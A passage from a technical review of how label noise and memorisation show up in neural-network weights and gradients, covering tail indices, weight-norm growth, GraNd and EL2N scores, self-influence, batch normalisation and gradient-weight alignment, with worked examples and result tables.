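Loftus tested the weight norm itself, also on MNIST, by training a network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units for 30 epochs per run. The runs covered 21 noise levels, five percentage points apart, with three random seeds at each. Loftus then measured how well each property of the trained weights predicted accuracy on correctly labelled test images, which falls as the training labels get noisier.

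The score was a leave-one-out R². Loftus fitted a straight line to 20 of the noise levels, predicted the accuracy at the one left out, and repeated this for every level. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average accuracy, and a negative value means they were worse. The global weight norm scored 0.044, while the tail index of one hidden layer scored 0.984.

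The tail index describes the largest eigenvalues of a layer. For a layer with weight matrix W and m rows, Loftus computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW/m. Each eigenvalue shows how strongly the layer stretches inputs along one direction. The Hill estimator then takes the top tenth of the eigenvalues, divides each by the threshold where that top tenth begins, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and inverts the average:

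α = 1 / (average of ln(λᵢ/λ₀))

Here λ₀ is the threshold and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues above it. If three eigenvalues are 2, 4 and 8 times the threshold, the average logarithm is 1.39 and α is about 0.7. If they are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times the threshold, α is about 5.6. So α is low when a few directions dominate the layer and high when the largest eigenvalues are of similar size.

Wrong labels raise the index because they share no pattern. Separating ten classes of digits takes a few strong directions, but memorising thousands of unrelated labels takes many. Loftus found that, in the first layer of a network trained on true labels, 6.4% of the eigenvalues were larger than a random matrix of that shape would produce, and the tail index was 2.1. With fully shuffled labels, the figures were 76% and 3.5. Both networks had passed 99% training accuracy, so that measure did not distinguish them.

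The index also changes as a network learns. It was 6.5 in that layer before training, so a high value can mean that the network has learned little. Loftus checked for this by comparing networks at the same training loss, and the clean and shuffled runs still differed.

Other details of the method are less settled. Moving the threshold between the 70th and 95th percentiles shifted the index of a typical trained network between 1.47 and 1.87. The estimate also needs at least about 50 eigenvalues, which rules out a ten-class output layer. In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the best predictor was instead the effective rank, which measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. Loftus picked the best layer and property for each architecture after comparing them, which tends to make results look better than they are.

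A lower index is not always a good sign either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) applies WeightWatcher, a tool for analysing weight matrices, to networks that learn to generalise and much later lose that ability. The average index was about 2 when the networks generalised best, and in one network the index of some layers fell below 2 as test accuracy dropped. On that reading, values below about 2 indicate overfitting, though the numbers may be hard to compare because the index can be estimated in different ways.

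### Human errors and changed settings

Random relabelling is an easy test, so Loftus also tried the method on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by people. To calibrate the detector, Loftus trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with five known levels of random noise and fitted a straight line relating the tail index to the noise level. The detector estimated 0% noise on clean data. Its estimate was within 3 percentage points on a set of human labels with about 9% wrong, but 9 points too low on a set with about 40% wrong. Loftus attributes the underestimate to the way people make mistakes. They confuse cats with dogs far more often than cats with trucks, whereas the calibration noise spreads errors evenly.

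Calibration also limits the detector's practical use, because it requires a dataset with trustworthy labels to which somebody can add known amounts of noise. A team with such a dataset could still use the detector on later deliveries of similar data.

The detector works only while the training settings stay the same. In a second experiment, Loftus kept the MNIST labels clean and trained 180 configurations that varied in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. No measure predicted test accuracy well.

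| Measure of the trained weights | R² when noise varies | R² when settings vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index of one layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Global weight norm | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of the layers' norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest stretch factor of any layer | below 0 | 0.103 |

The clean networks all scored between 91.1% and 98.6%, which left little variation to predict. But the failure recurred on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged more widely, from 62.7% to 78.8%. The norm did slightly better than the tail index there. Loftus's explanation is that settings such as weight decay change the scale of the weights, which norms measure directly, while noise changes the shape of the eigenvalue distribution. A norm from an unfamiliar run may therefore reflect the settings more than the labels.

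### Why the distance and norm results can both hold

Nagarajan and Kolter found a clear trend on MNIST, but Loftus found almost none on the same dataset. An obvious explanation is that they measured the weight norm from different points, which matters because the norm of a wide network mostly reflects its random starting values.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Loftus used PyTorch, whose default starting values give this network a norm of about 17.4, varying by only about 0.01 between random seeds. Suppose that clean labels move the weights by 5 and random labels move them by 10, both at right angles to the starting weights. The final norms are then 18.1 and 20.1. The starting norm shrinks the gap from 5 to 2, but that is still about 200 times larger than the variation between seeds. R² depends on how well a line fits the data, not on the size of the effect. If distance had grown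 steadily with noise in this way, the norm would have predicted accuracy fairly well too.

The stopping rule is a more likely cause. Loftus trained every network for 30 epochs, so those with many random labels had no extra time to fit them. If the norm rises with noise while the network can still fit the labels, and falls once it cannot, the best straight line is nearly flat and R² is close to zero, even though the norm changes a good deal. The low R² rules out a straight-line relation between norm and noise, but not a curved one, which would be harder to use.

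Other whole-network measures also depend on timing. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) tracks persistence, a topological measure computed from distances, while a ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10. Persistence started lower in the noisy run than in a clean run with the same seed, then stayed higher from epoch 20 or 30 onward, depending on how the distances were computed. Before then, treating high persistence as a sign of noise would give the wrong answer.

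### Norm growth on purely random data

*How does memorization affect l2?*, a short blog post by Ziming Liu (2026), reports a case in which norm growth does rise and then fall. Each input was nine random numbers, and every label was drawn at random from 17 classes, independently of the input, so a network could only memorise. Liu trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on datasets that doubled in size from 50 to 25,600 examples, using Adam for 1,000 steps, and recorded the weight-norm drift.

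The drift increased with each doubling of the dataset size up to 3,200 examples and then decreased. Up to 1,600 examples, it closely followed the dataset size raised to the power 0.27, minus a constant.

Liu suggests that the peak marks the network's capacity. Specifying one of 17 classes takes about 4.1 bits, so if each of roughly 10,000 weights can store 2 bits, the network can memorise about 5,000 labels. That is the same order of magnitude as the 3,200 examples at the peak. With fewer examples, the network can memorise the labels without moving its weights much. With more, conflicting examples push the weights in opposite directions and the pushes cancel. With endless random examples, the best prediction would be a probability of 1/17 for every class, which doesn't require large weights.

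The estimate matches the peak only loosely. It assumes 2 bits per weight, and it would rise to about 6,300 labels if it counted all 12,817 weights in that network. Because the dataset sizes double each time, the true peak could be anywhere between 1,600 and 6,400 examples.

Linear models provide better support for the idea. According to *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023), the norm of the least-squares solution rises and then falls as examples are added to a model with a fixed number of weights. With 100 weights, standard normal inputs and purely random labels of variance 1, the smallest-norm least-squares solution for n examples has an average squared norm of n/(99 − n) when n < 99 and 100/(n − 101) when n > 101. The table shows the square root of that average.

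| Random examples (n) | Typical weight norm |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 3.16 |
| 110 | 3.33 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 0.58 |

These are exact solutions, so the peak does not come from stopping training too early. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model with just enough freedom to fit its data is extremely sensitive to noise. With fewer examples, many weight vectors fit the labels, and the smallest has a fairly small norm. With more examples, the model can only average over conflicting labels. For nonlinear networks, *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) places the critical point where the number of examples is on the order of the number of weights, which again matches Liu's peak only roughly.

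Another possible explanation is that 1,000 steps were too few for the larger datasets. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so with Liu's learning rate of 0.001 a weight can move by about 1 at most over the whole run, and the network may not have had enough steps to memorise 6,400 examples. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 steps would help to separate the two explanations. If the time limit caused the peak, the peak should shift to larger datasets. If capacity caused it, the peak should stay near the same size, while the norms on small datasets keep rising because larger weights reduce the cross-entropy loss even after the network gets every label right. Both the time limit and capacity may well have contributed.

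Under either explanation, the same drift can occur at two very different dataset sizes, one on each side of the peak, so we can't infer the amount of random data from the drift. Liu's peak over dataset size is also different from the peak over training time at which some methods stop training. A peak in the norm doesn't reliably mark a peak in error either. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* fixes the number of examples and varies the number of weights instead, and in some settings the norm peaks but the error on new data does not.

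### Noisy text in language-model pretraining

A large language model often sees each piece of its training text only once, which gives it little chance to memorise noise. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise makes training diverge under these conditions, meaning that the loss jumps up and stays up. They inserted random tokens (words or pieces of words) into clean text, much as hash codes turn up in web pages.

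Researchers trained models with 540 million weights on text containing different shares of noise, using 20 random seeds at each noise level and drawing the inserted tokens from a set of five. No run diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and every run diverged at 70%. Raising the learning rate on clean text produced divergence at similar rates. A higher learning rate made the weights larger, but a higher share of noise did not, and the noisy runs that diverged had smaller weight norms than the clean runs that diverged.

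The weight norm therefore reflected the learning rate but not the noise, even when noise made up more than half of the text. One plausible reason is that the models trained for less than one epoch, so they could not fit the random tokens through repetition. Another is that they trained with AdamW, so larger gradients would not have produced much longer steps.

A different measurement, the largest attention logit, did separate the two causes. Attention logits are the scores that determine how much weight each token in a transformer gives to the others. Zhang, Garg and colleagues recorded the largest one at step 1,000. On clean text, some runs diverged once this value exceeded about 4,000 for a given learning rate. On noisy text, some runs diverged above about 1,800, and the value never reached 4,000. They suggest that a diverging run with a value between the two thresholds probably has a data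 problem. The thresholds held for several model sizes, but they come from one family of architectures and training settings. Adding a normalisation step inside the attention layers lowered the logits and prevented divergence at every noise level they tried.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured how far the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, moved from their pretrained values during fine-tuning on several kinds of text. These included a set of Wikipedia articles and the same articles with the words of each in random order, which leaves little to learn beyond how often each word occurs.

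Altaf also measured the stable rank of the change, which is the squared norm of a matrix divided by the square of its largest stretch factor. The table gives it as a fraction of the highest possible rank. A low value means the change is concentrated in a few directions.

| Training data | Qwen: distance | Qwen: stable rank | SmolLM2: distance | SmolLM2: stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 12.1 | 0.093 | 17.4 | 0.020 |
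| Same text, words shuffled | 12.3 | 0.042 | 20.8 | 0.009 |
| Python code, about 700 steps | 6.3 | 0.094 | 8.8 | 0.034 |
| Python code, about 1,800 steps | 10.1 | 0.114 | 14.6 | 0.042 |

Shuffling the words raised the distance by 2% in one model and by 20% in the other. The 20% increase is larger than the difference between two seeds on ordinary text (17.4 and 17.2), so the effect is probably real. Training on code for about 2.6 times as many steps, which also meant more code, raised the distance by 60% or more, so the number of steps mattered far more than whether the text made sense.

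A second comparison used wrong labels in preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which is labelled "better". Altaf trained Qwen on 10,000 such pairs, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On pairs held back from training, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. The weights moved by 1.37 in both cases. In this experiment, which covers one model and rather weak preference learning, the distance the weights moved did not distinguish useful labels from useless ones.

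The stable rank did distinguish the shuffled text, but in a surprising way. Shuffled words concentrated the change in fewer directions, whereas random labels in Loftus's networks spread the learning over many. The difference may be that Loftus's networks memorised their random labels, while the language models hardly fitted the shuffled text. Qwen's average training loss was 5.4 on shuffled text, against 2.2 on ordinary text. Altaf tested whether the models were mostly learning to favour frequent words, but found that updates from meaningful data also lined up with word frequency, and left the result unexplained. A detector calibrated on memorised errors could therefore give the wrong result on data that a model fails to memorise.

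### Norm growth in runs that fail

Rapid norm growth can also be a sign that a run is failing for reasons unrelated to the data. Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation. They counted a run as failed if its loss became undefined or its final accuracy was below a preset threshold, such as 45% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In these runs, weight-norm growth usually differed between failed and successful runs by the second or third epoch.

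A predictor using the training settings and data from the first five epochs ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 0.991 to 0.999, depending on the network and dataset. Adding weight-norm growth and a measure of gradient consistency to the loss and accuracy curves raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.021. Both signals were added at once, so this comparison does not isolate the norm's contribution.

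The failures came from poor settings, since Naik and colleagues added no label noise. Their result makes norm growth harder to use as a sign of bad data, because a learning rate that is too high also commonly causes a sudden rise. The two causes need different remedies, and in the pretraining experiments only the learning rate raised the norm.

### Norm growth as a sign of learning

Some researchers have read norm growth in the opposite way, as a sign that the data are worth learning from. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, wanted a program to choose which of several tasks a network should practise next. One of their signals, the L2 gain, is the change in the squared weight norm after a training step on a batch from one task:

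L2 gain = ‖θ′‖² − ‖θ‖²

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step. The reasoning comes from the minimum description length principle, by which a model should become more complex only if this lets it describe the data much more compactly. The weights should then grow most on data with patterns that the network can use, and the program should choose more of those data.

The first test suited the idea well. It used eleven sets of text generated from statistical models of the King James Bible. The simplest model ignored the preceding characters and the most elaborate used the previous ten, so the sets ranged from nearly random characters to much more structured text. In this experiment, norm growth favoured structure over noise. Using the L2 gain, the program quickly moved to the most structured set, although text from the models using more than about six characters is hard to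 tell apart by eye.

The signal was unreliable on other tasks. When the network had to copy random sequences several times, choosing tasks by L2 gain was much worse than choosing them at random. Graves and colleagues concluded that an increase in the norm is not a reliable measure of increased complexity. The signal was also unreliable without a penalty on large weights, presumably because nothing then made the weights shrink when the network learned nothing from the data.

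That penalty may explain why the two readings differ. It shrinks the weights at every step, so the norm rises only if the data consistently push the weights outwards. Random characters that the network cannot memorise don't push consistently, but wrong labels do if they stay the same each time the network sees them, and the norm can then grow as the network fits them.

How the norm changes also depends on training conditions in grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs that generalised clearly later than they memorised. By the time the networks generalised, the norm had fallen to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a run would generalise, though runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), however, networks trained with Adam generalised while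 their norm kept rising. A network can therefore learn the real pattern without its norm falling, and a rising norm does not prove that it is memorising errors.

### One number cannot name the bad examples

Even a perfect measure of the noise level would not show which labels are wrong. For example, if one label is flipped in each of four of the 100 pairs in the earlier model's cluster of trucks, fitting the flipped labels needs a norm of about 40. The norm is the same for all 3,921,225 possible choices of the four pairs.

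One could try to find the mislabelled examples by removing examples and training again. With four wrong labels in that model, correcting one lowers the norm from 40 to about 34.6, a visible change. With 5,000 wrong labels, each in a pair of its own, the norm is about 1,414 and correcting one lowers it by only 0.14. Variation between training runs could easily hide a change of one part in 10,000, and testing every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take at least 50,000 runs. The need for so many runs also makes the memorisation score impractical to compute directly.

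More modestly, Loftus proposes using a whole-network measure as a first check that takes little compute, then examining individual examples if the check suggests a problem. A whole-network measure can also compare groups of data. If two suppliers each labelled half of a dataset, training the same network on each half under identical settings might show which half is noisier.

Graves and colleagues drew each batch from a single task so that they could attribute the change in the weights to that task. Attributing a change to a single example requires that example's gradient before it is averaged with the others in the batch.

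## How far one example moves the weights

In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient for a single example is the prediction error multiplied by the layer's input. A wrong label therefore produces a large gradient only after the network has learned the true pattern and before it has memorised the wrong label.

### Prediction error times input

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns an input x into a probability for each class. The layer has one row of weights wⱼ for each class j. It computes a raw score zⱼ = wⱼ · x for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

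pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If c is the labelled class, the cross-entropy loss is −log p꜀, which equals −z꜀ + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …). As zⱼ rises, the second term rises at the rate pⱼ. For the labelled class, the first term also falls at the rate 1. The score zⱼ changes with the weights wⱼ at the rate x, so the gradient for row j is

gⱼ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) x

where yⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The length of the whole gradient is then the product of two lengths:

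‖g‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖

Suppose there are three classes and an image belongs to class 1. The table shows the length of the error vector p − y at different stages of training.

| Stage | Prediction | Label | Error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1 or 2 | 0.82 |
| True pattern learned | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 (correct) | 0.12 |
| True pattern learned | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 2 (wrong) | 1.31 |
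| Wrong label memorised | (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) | 2 (wrong) | 0.012 |

Before training, the label makes no difference to the length of the error vector. Once the network recognises the class, the wrong label gives an error nearly eleven times as long as the correct label does, close to the maximum of √2. After the network memorises the wrong label, the error's length is about 0.012, shorter than the correctly labelled image's error in the middle of training. A gradient measured at the end of training therefore shows little about which labels the network had to memorise.

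The gradient also scales with the length of the input x, so if two images have the same error but one has a feature vector twice as long, its gradient is twice as long. In a deep network, x is the feature vector that the earlier layers compute, and the gradients of those layers depend on the rest of the network as well as on the error.

### Two scores based on the size of the push

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores for deciding which training examples matter. The GraNd score (gradient norm) of an example is the average length of its gradient at a given point in training, taken over several independent runs. The EL2N score (error L2 norm) is the average length of its error vector:

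GraNd = average of ‖g‖, EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖

In a softmax layer, GraNd and EL2N differ only by the factor ‖x‖. In deeper networks, EL2N approximates GraNd if the gradients of the raw scores are roughly at right angles to each other and similar in length across classes and examples. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation became good after a few epochs.

They chose the gradient norm because it limits how much an example can affect the others. Leaving one example out of a training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on a second example by the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. The inner product cannot exceed the product of the gradients' lengths, so an example with a short gradient has little effect on the rest at that step. An example with a long gradient can also have little effect, because its gradient may be at right angles to the others or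 other long gradients may cancel it.

Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs, removed the lowest-scoring examples and trained new networks on the rest. With EL2N scores from early in training, they could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of about one percentage point at most. Scores from a single run worked less well, which suggests that much of one run's ranking reflects its particular weights.

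This method keeps the high-scoring examples, where label errors should be concentrated. When Paul and colleagues shuffled 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the affected images tended to score higher than the others, and higher than they had with their original labels. But the highest scorers in the original dataset included images that were blurry, taken from odd angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. EL2N at epoch 20 also showed no apparent correlation with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang had published for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images. Those images make up only 2% of the training set, so the comparison is limited, but it doesn't support using EL2N as a faster-to-compute substitute for the memorisation score.

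### A score that seemed to work before training

The 2021 version of the study also reported that GraNd scores computed at initialisation, before any training, could select subsets that gave better accuracy than random subsets of the same size. This suggested that a randomly initialised network already contained information about which examples were important.

The softmax example gives a reason to doubt GraNd scores computed at initialisation. An untrained network gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, so the error norm is about √(1 − 1/C) for every example, or 0.95 with ten classes. The gradient norm therefore varies between examples mainly with the length of the input. Kirsch (2023) made this argument in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* and tested it on CIFAR-10. In three separate implementations, GraNd at initialisation ranked the images in nearly the same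 order as the norms of their pixel values, though less closely in one of them.

Kirsch then repeated the pruning experiment with an updated version of the original code and with a fast PyTorch network that trains in 12 epochs. Neither GraNd at initialisation nor the input norm did better than random pruning, and in the fast network GraNd did worse. GraNd did work after some training, about as well as EL2N, and its results resembled those the original study had reported for initialisation.

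The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues used. Its function for loading saved networks took a step number and loaded the latest save if it received none. It also treated step 0 as missing, so a request for the untrained network returned the most recent one. The "initialisation" scores had therefore come from trained networks. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They have since published a corrected version that withdraws the claim about initialisation.

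The correction matters especially for label errors. At initialisation the weights contain no information about the labels, so a gradient norm averaged over many random starts cannot show which labels are wrong. The network first has to learn enough from the other examples for its prediction to contradict the wrong label.

### Self-influence

The gradient norm treats all directions of weight movement alike, but moving the weights the same distance can raise the loss on other examples more in some directions than in others. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, account for this. Koh and Liang (2017) used them in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* to estimate how removing one training example would change a trained model, without retraining it. The estimate uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes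 how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing example i shifts the weights by about (1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ, where n is the number of training examples and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i.

The self-influence of an example is the effect of this shift on the example's own loss:

self-influence(i) = gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Self-influence divided by n estimates how much an example's loss would rise if the model had trained without that example. It is therefore similar to the memorisation score, but uses loss instead of probability.

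In the two-truck model, the Hessian makes self-influence depend on the gradient's direction as well as its length. With inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 along w₁ and 0.01 along w₂. A gradient of length 1 gives a self-influence of 1 along w₁ and 100 along w₂. The trucks constrain w₁ strongly and w₂ only weakly, because changing w₁ alters each prediction ten times as much as the same change in w₂. An unusual example that pushes along w₂ can therefore move the weights a long way.

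Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, after flipping 10% of the labels. They trained a logistic regression model on the words in each email, then simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong labels. Checking in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and the advantage held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

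The method has a firmer basis in logistic regression than in neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, a condition that large networks rarely meet. Koh and Liang still got useful estimates from a convolutional network that had only 2,616 weights and had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss had a correlation of 0.86. Inverting the Hessian of a network with millions of weights takes too much computation, so in practice one has to approximate the inverse. Self-influence also fades once a model has fitted the example, because the formula contains the gradient twice.

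### How wrong labels push against correct ones

The combined gradient of a group of examples can be much smaller than their individual gradients suggest. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured this with a procedure they call gradient accounting. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label, trained a ResNet-9 for 50 epochs, and computed two gradients for each layer, one from all the mislabelled images and one from all the correctly labelled ones.

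The two gradients had about the same length, although correctly labelled images outnumbered mislabelled ones nine to one. They also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Between epochs 10 and 30, while the network was memorising most of the wrong labels, the cosine of the angle between the gradients was below −0.75 most of the time in every layer (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Results were similar for MNIST, for SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and for two larger networks.

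The near-equal lengths are partly a consequence of the cancellation, because two gradients that almost add up to zero must have almost the same length, however many examples produced each. This may be why the pattern depended so little on the noise level. Even with only 1% of the labels wrong, the mislabelled images contributed only slightly less than all the others. The amount of cancellation is more informative. The combined gradient was much shorter than either part, so the weights moved comparatively little even though the wrong and correct labels pushed them strongly in nearly opposite directions. A record of weight movement alone would not show most of that conflict.

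Maini and colleagues conclude that a mislabelled image has a gradient roughly ten times as long as that of a correctly labelled one, which agrees with the ratio of nearly eleven in the softmax example. But they compared the lengths of two sums of gradients. Gradients of correctly labelled images can also cancel when summed, so the sums do not give the typical length of a single image's gradient.

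The experiment also does not distinguish mislabelled images from unusual but correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues repeated it without adding noise, comparing ordinary images with the small minority whose labels networks often fail to predict unless trained on those images. This minority again contributed about as much gradient as all the rest.

A large gradient does not always mean that the network is learning much from an example. Paul and colleagues ranked images by EL2N score and measured, for groups of 100 consecutive images, how quickly the network's response to small weight changes was changing. The response changed faster for higher-scoring groups, but when 10% of the labels were randomised, the rate dropped sharply for the very highest scorers. They suspect that these images were too difficult to learn, so their large gradients had little lasting effect.

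### How batch normalisation amplifies an outlier

The effect of one example also depends on the network's architecture. Batch normalisation divides a unit's values by the batch standard deviation σ and then multiplies them by a learned scale γ, so it multiplies every deviation from the batch mean by γ/σ. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) calculates how this affects a single outlier, such as a mislabelled image, when the network already classifies the rest of the batch well.

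They compared a single gradient step with and without batch normalisation, starting from the same weights, and looked at the outlier's margin, which measures how firmly the network predicts its label. If the outlier's input has little in common with the others and the effect through the other images is negligible, the margin grows faster by the factor

(γ/σ)² × κ², with κ = 1 − (1 + t²)/B

where B is the batch size and t is the outlier's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations. The ratio γ/σ enters twice because it lengthens the gradient and then also magnifies the effect of the resulting weight change on the output. The factor κ is below 1 because the outlier is part of the batch and so raises the standard deviation that divides it.

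With a batch of 256 and an outlier five standard deviations from the mean, κ² is about 0.81. Compared with training without batch normalisation, the margin then grows about 3.2 times as fast if γ/σ is 2, but about a fifth more slowly if γ/σ is 1. Batch normalisation therefore amplifies the growth only when γ/σ is high enough. Doan and colleagues argue that outliers themselves raise this ratio, because examples the network has not yet fitted push γ upwards while σ mostly reflects the typical examples.

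Doubling the weights that lead into a unit doubles σ and halves γ/σ without changing any predictions. Doan and colleagues therefore compare matched networks, or look at how the ratio changes with the share of wrong labels in one architecture, and do not treat any particular value as a threshold.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained five kinds of image network, from the small LeNet to ResNet-50, on four datasets with flipped labels. The versions with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels in every comparison. Adding a penalty on γ/σ to the loss also cut accuracy on corrupted labels from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on the uncorrupted examples stayed close to 100%.

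Batch normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so an outlier's error also moves the weights along the inputs of the other images. The same example can therefore have a different gradient in a different batch, which may account for part of the variation in its gradient within one network. Gradient norms from networks with and without batch normalisation are also not directly comparable.

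### Moving the weights and changing the predictions

A large movement of the weights may hardly change what the network predicts. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, define separate measures for the two effects. Let w be the weights after training on all the data and w₋ᵢ the weights after training without example i. The information that example i gives the weights is

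½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

where the matrix Σ sets how much a change in each direction counts. If every direction counts equally, this is proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The information that the example gives the predictions, in its simplest form, is

½ × average of ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w₋ᵢ)‖² over new inputs x

where f(x; w) is the network's output.

In the two-truck model, two training examples can move the weights the same distance but provide very different amounts of information about the predictions. Suppose the new inputs are also trucks, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) in equal numbers, and one training example shifts the weights by (1, 0) while another shifts them by (0, 1). The first changes each prediction by 1, so it provides 0.5 units of information. The second changes each prediction by only 0.1, so it provides 0.005 units, a hundredth as much.

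Harutyunyan and colleagues show that, for small changes, the second measure equals the first with a particular choice of Σ, which discounts directions that barely affect the outputs. A monitor that records only the distance does not discount these directions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoided retraining the network without each example in turn by using a linear approximation around its starting weights. They checked the approximation against real retraining on sets of 1,000 images. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in predictions was about 0.88 to 0.90 for pretrained networks without weight decay, but only 0.03 for a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The method therefore suits fine-tuning better than training from random weights.

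On three image tasks with 10% random labels, mislabelled images contributed more information to the predictions on average than correctly labelled ones. Images from rare classes in a set of diseased cassava leaves also contributed more, as did cats in a combined "pets" class of 200 cats and 4,000 dogs. Measuring the effect on predictions instead of weights removes one source of confusion but still does not distinguish label errors from rare cases.

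The scores also depended on the network. Correlations between the scores from four pretrained architectures ranged from 0.23 to 0.45. When Harutyunyan and colleagues kept one architecture and changed only the random starting values of its last layer, the correlation was about 0.36. An example's influence depends heavily on the run, so a list of suspect examples from a single network is probably not very reliable.

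### Gradient-weight alignment

Gradient length also ignores whether an example pushes the weights outwards or inwards. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, score each example by the cosine of the angle between the weights and its negative gradient, the direction in which a training step on that example alone would move them:

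γᵢ = −⟨gᵢ, w⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

(This γ is unrelated to the scale in batch normalisation.) A positive value means that the example pushes the weights outwards, and a negative value means that it pushes them back towards zero. To describe the whole dataset, Hölzl and colleagues combine the scores into one number:

GWA = average of γᵢ / (excess kurtosis of the γᵢ + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. With an average alignment of 0.1, GWA is 0.083 for the normal distribution and 0.024 for the Laplace. The kurtosis correction lowers GWA when a few unusual examples have extreme scores.

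Calculating every example's full gradient would be slow, so the method uses only the last layer's gradient. This is the error times the features, both already available from the ordinary training step. On ImageNet this added about 2.5 seconds per epoch for a small vision transformer. Hölzl and colleagues also score each example when its batch comes up instead of scoring them all at the end of the epoch, but this choice made very little difference to the result.

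Leaving out the earlier layers improves the signal as well as the speed. Including them made the gradients more nearly perpendicular to the weights and the pattern less clear. Normalisation is probably one reason, since the inner product of the gradient and the weights is zero in scale-invariant layers.

For a softmax layer without bias terms, the inner product equals the raw score of the labelled class minus the average of all the raw scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The next table applies this to the three-class example, with inputs of length 1. The last column is the alignment multiplied by the length of the weights.

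| Label | Prediction | −⟨g, w⟩ | ‖g‖ | −⟨g, w⟩ / ‖g‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| 2 (wrong) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | −2.60 | 1.31 | −2.0 |
| 2, memorised | (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) | 0.05 | 0.012 | 4.3 |

As with the logistic loss, the mislabelled example pushes the weights inwards until the network memorises its label, and outwards afterwards. Once the label is memorised, the example's alignment is even higher than the correctly labelled example's, for weights of equal length. Unlike the gradient norm, the alignment does not fade to zero, but it stops signalling a problem and makes the example look correctly labelled.

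Hölzl and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The average alignment started near zero and rose sharply as the network memorised the labels. GWA rose with it, then fell while the average stayed high, so the shape of the alignment distribution still held some information that the average did not.

They also used GWA to decide when to stop training. The usual method sets aside part of the data as a validation set and stops when accuracy on it peaks. GWA needs no validation set, so all the data can be used for training. The next table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, on CIFAR-10 and two versions of the human-labelled CIFAR-10-N, in which 9% and 17% of the labels are wrong.

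| Network and share of wrong labels | 10% set aside | 1% set aside | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 0% | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 |
| Vision transformer, 9% | 78.31 | 78.70 | 78.93 |
| Vision transformer, 17% | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
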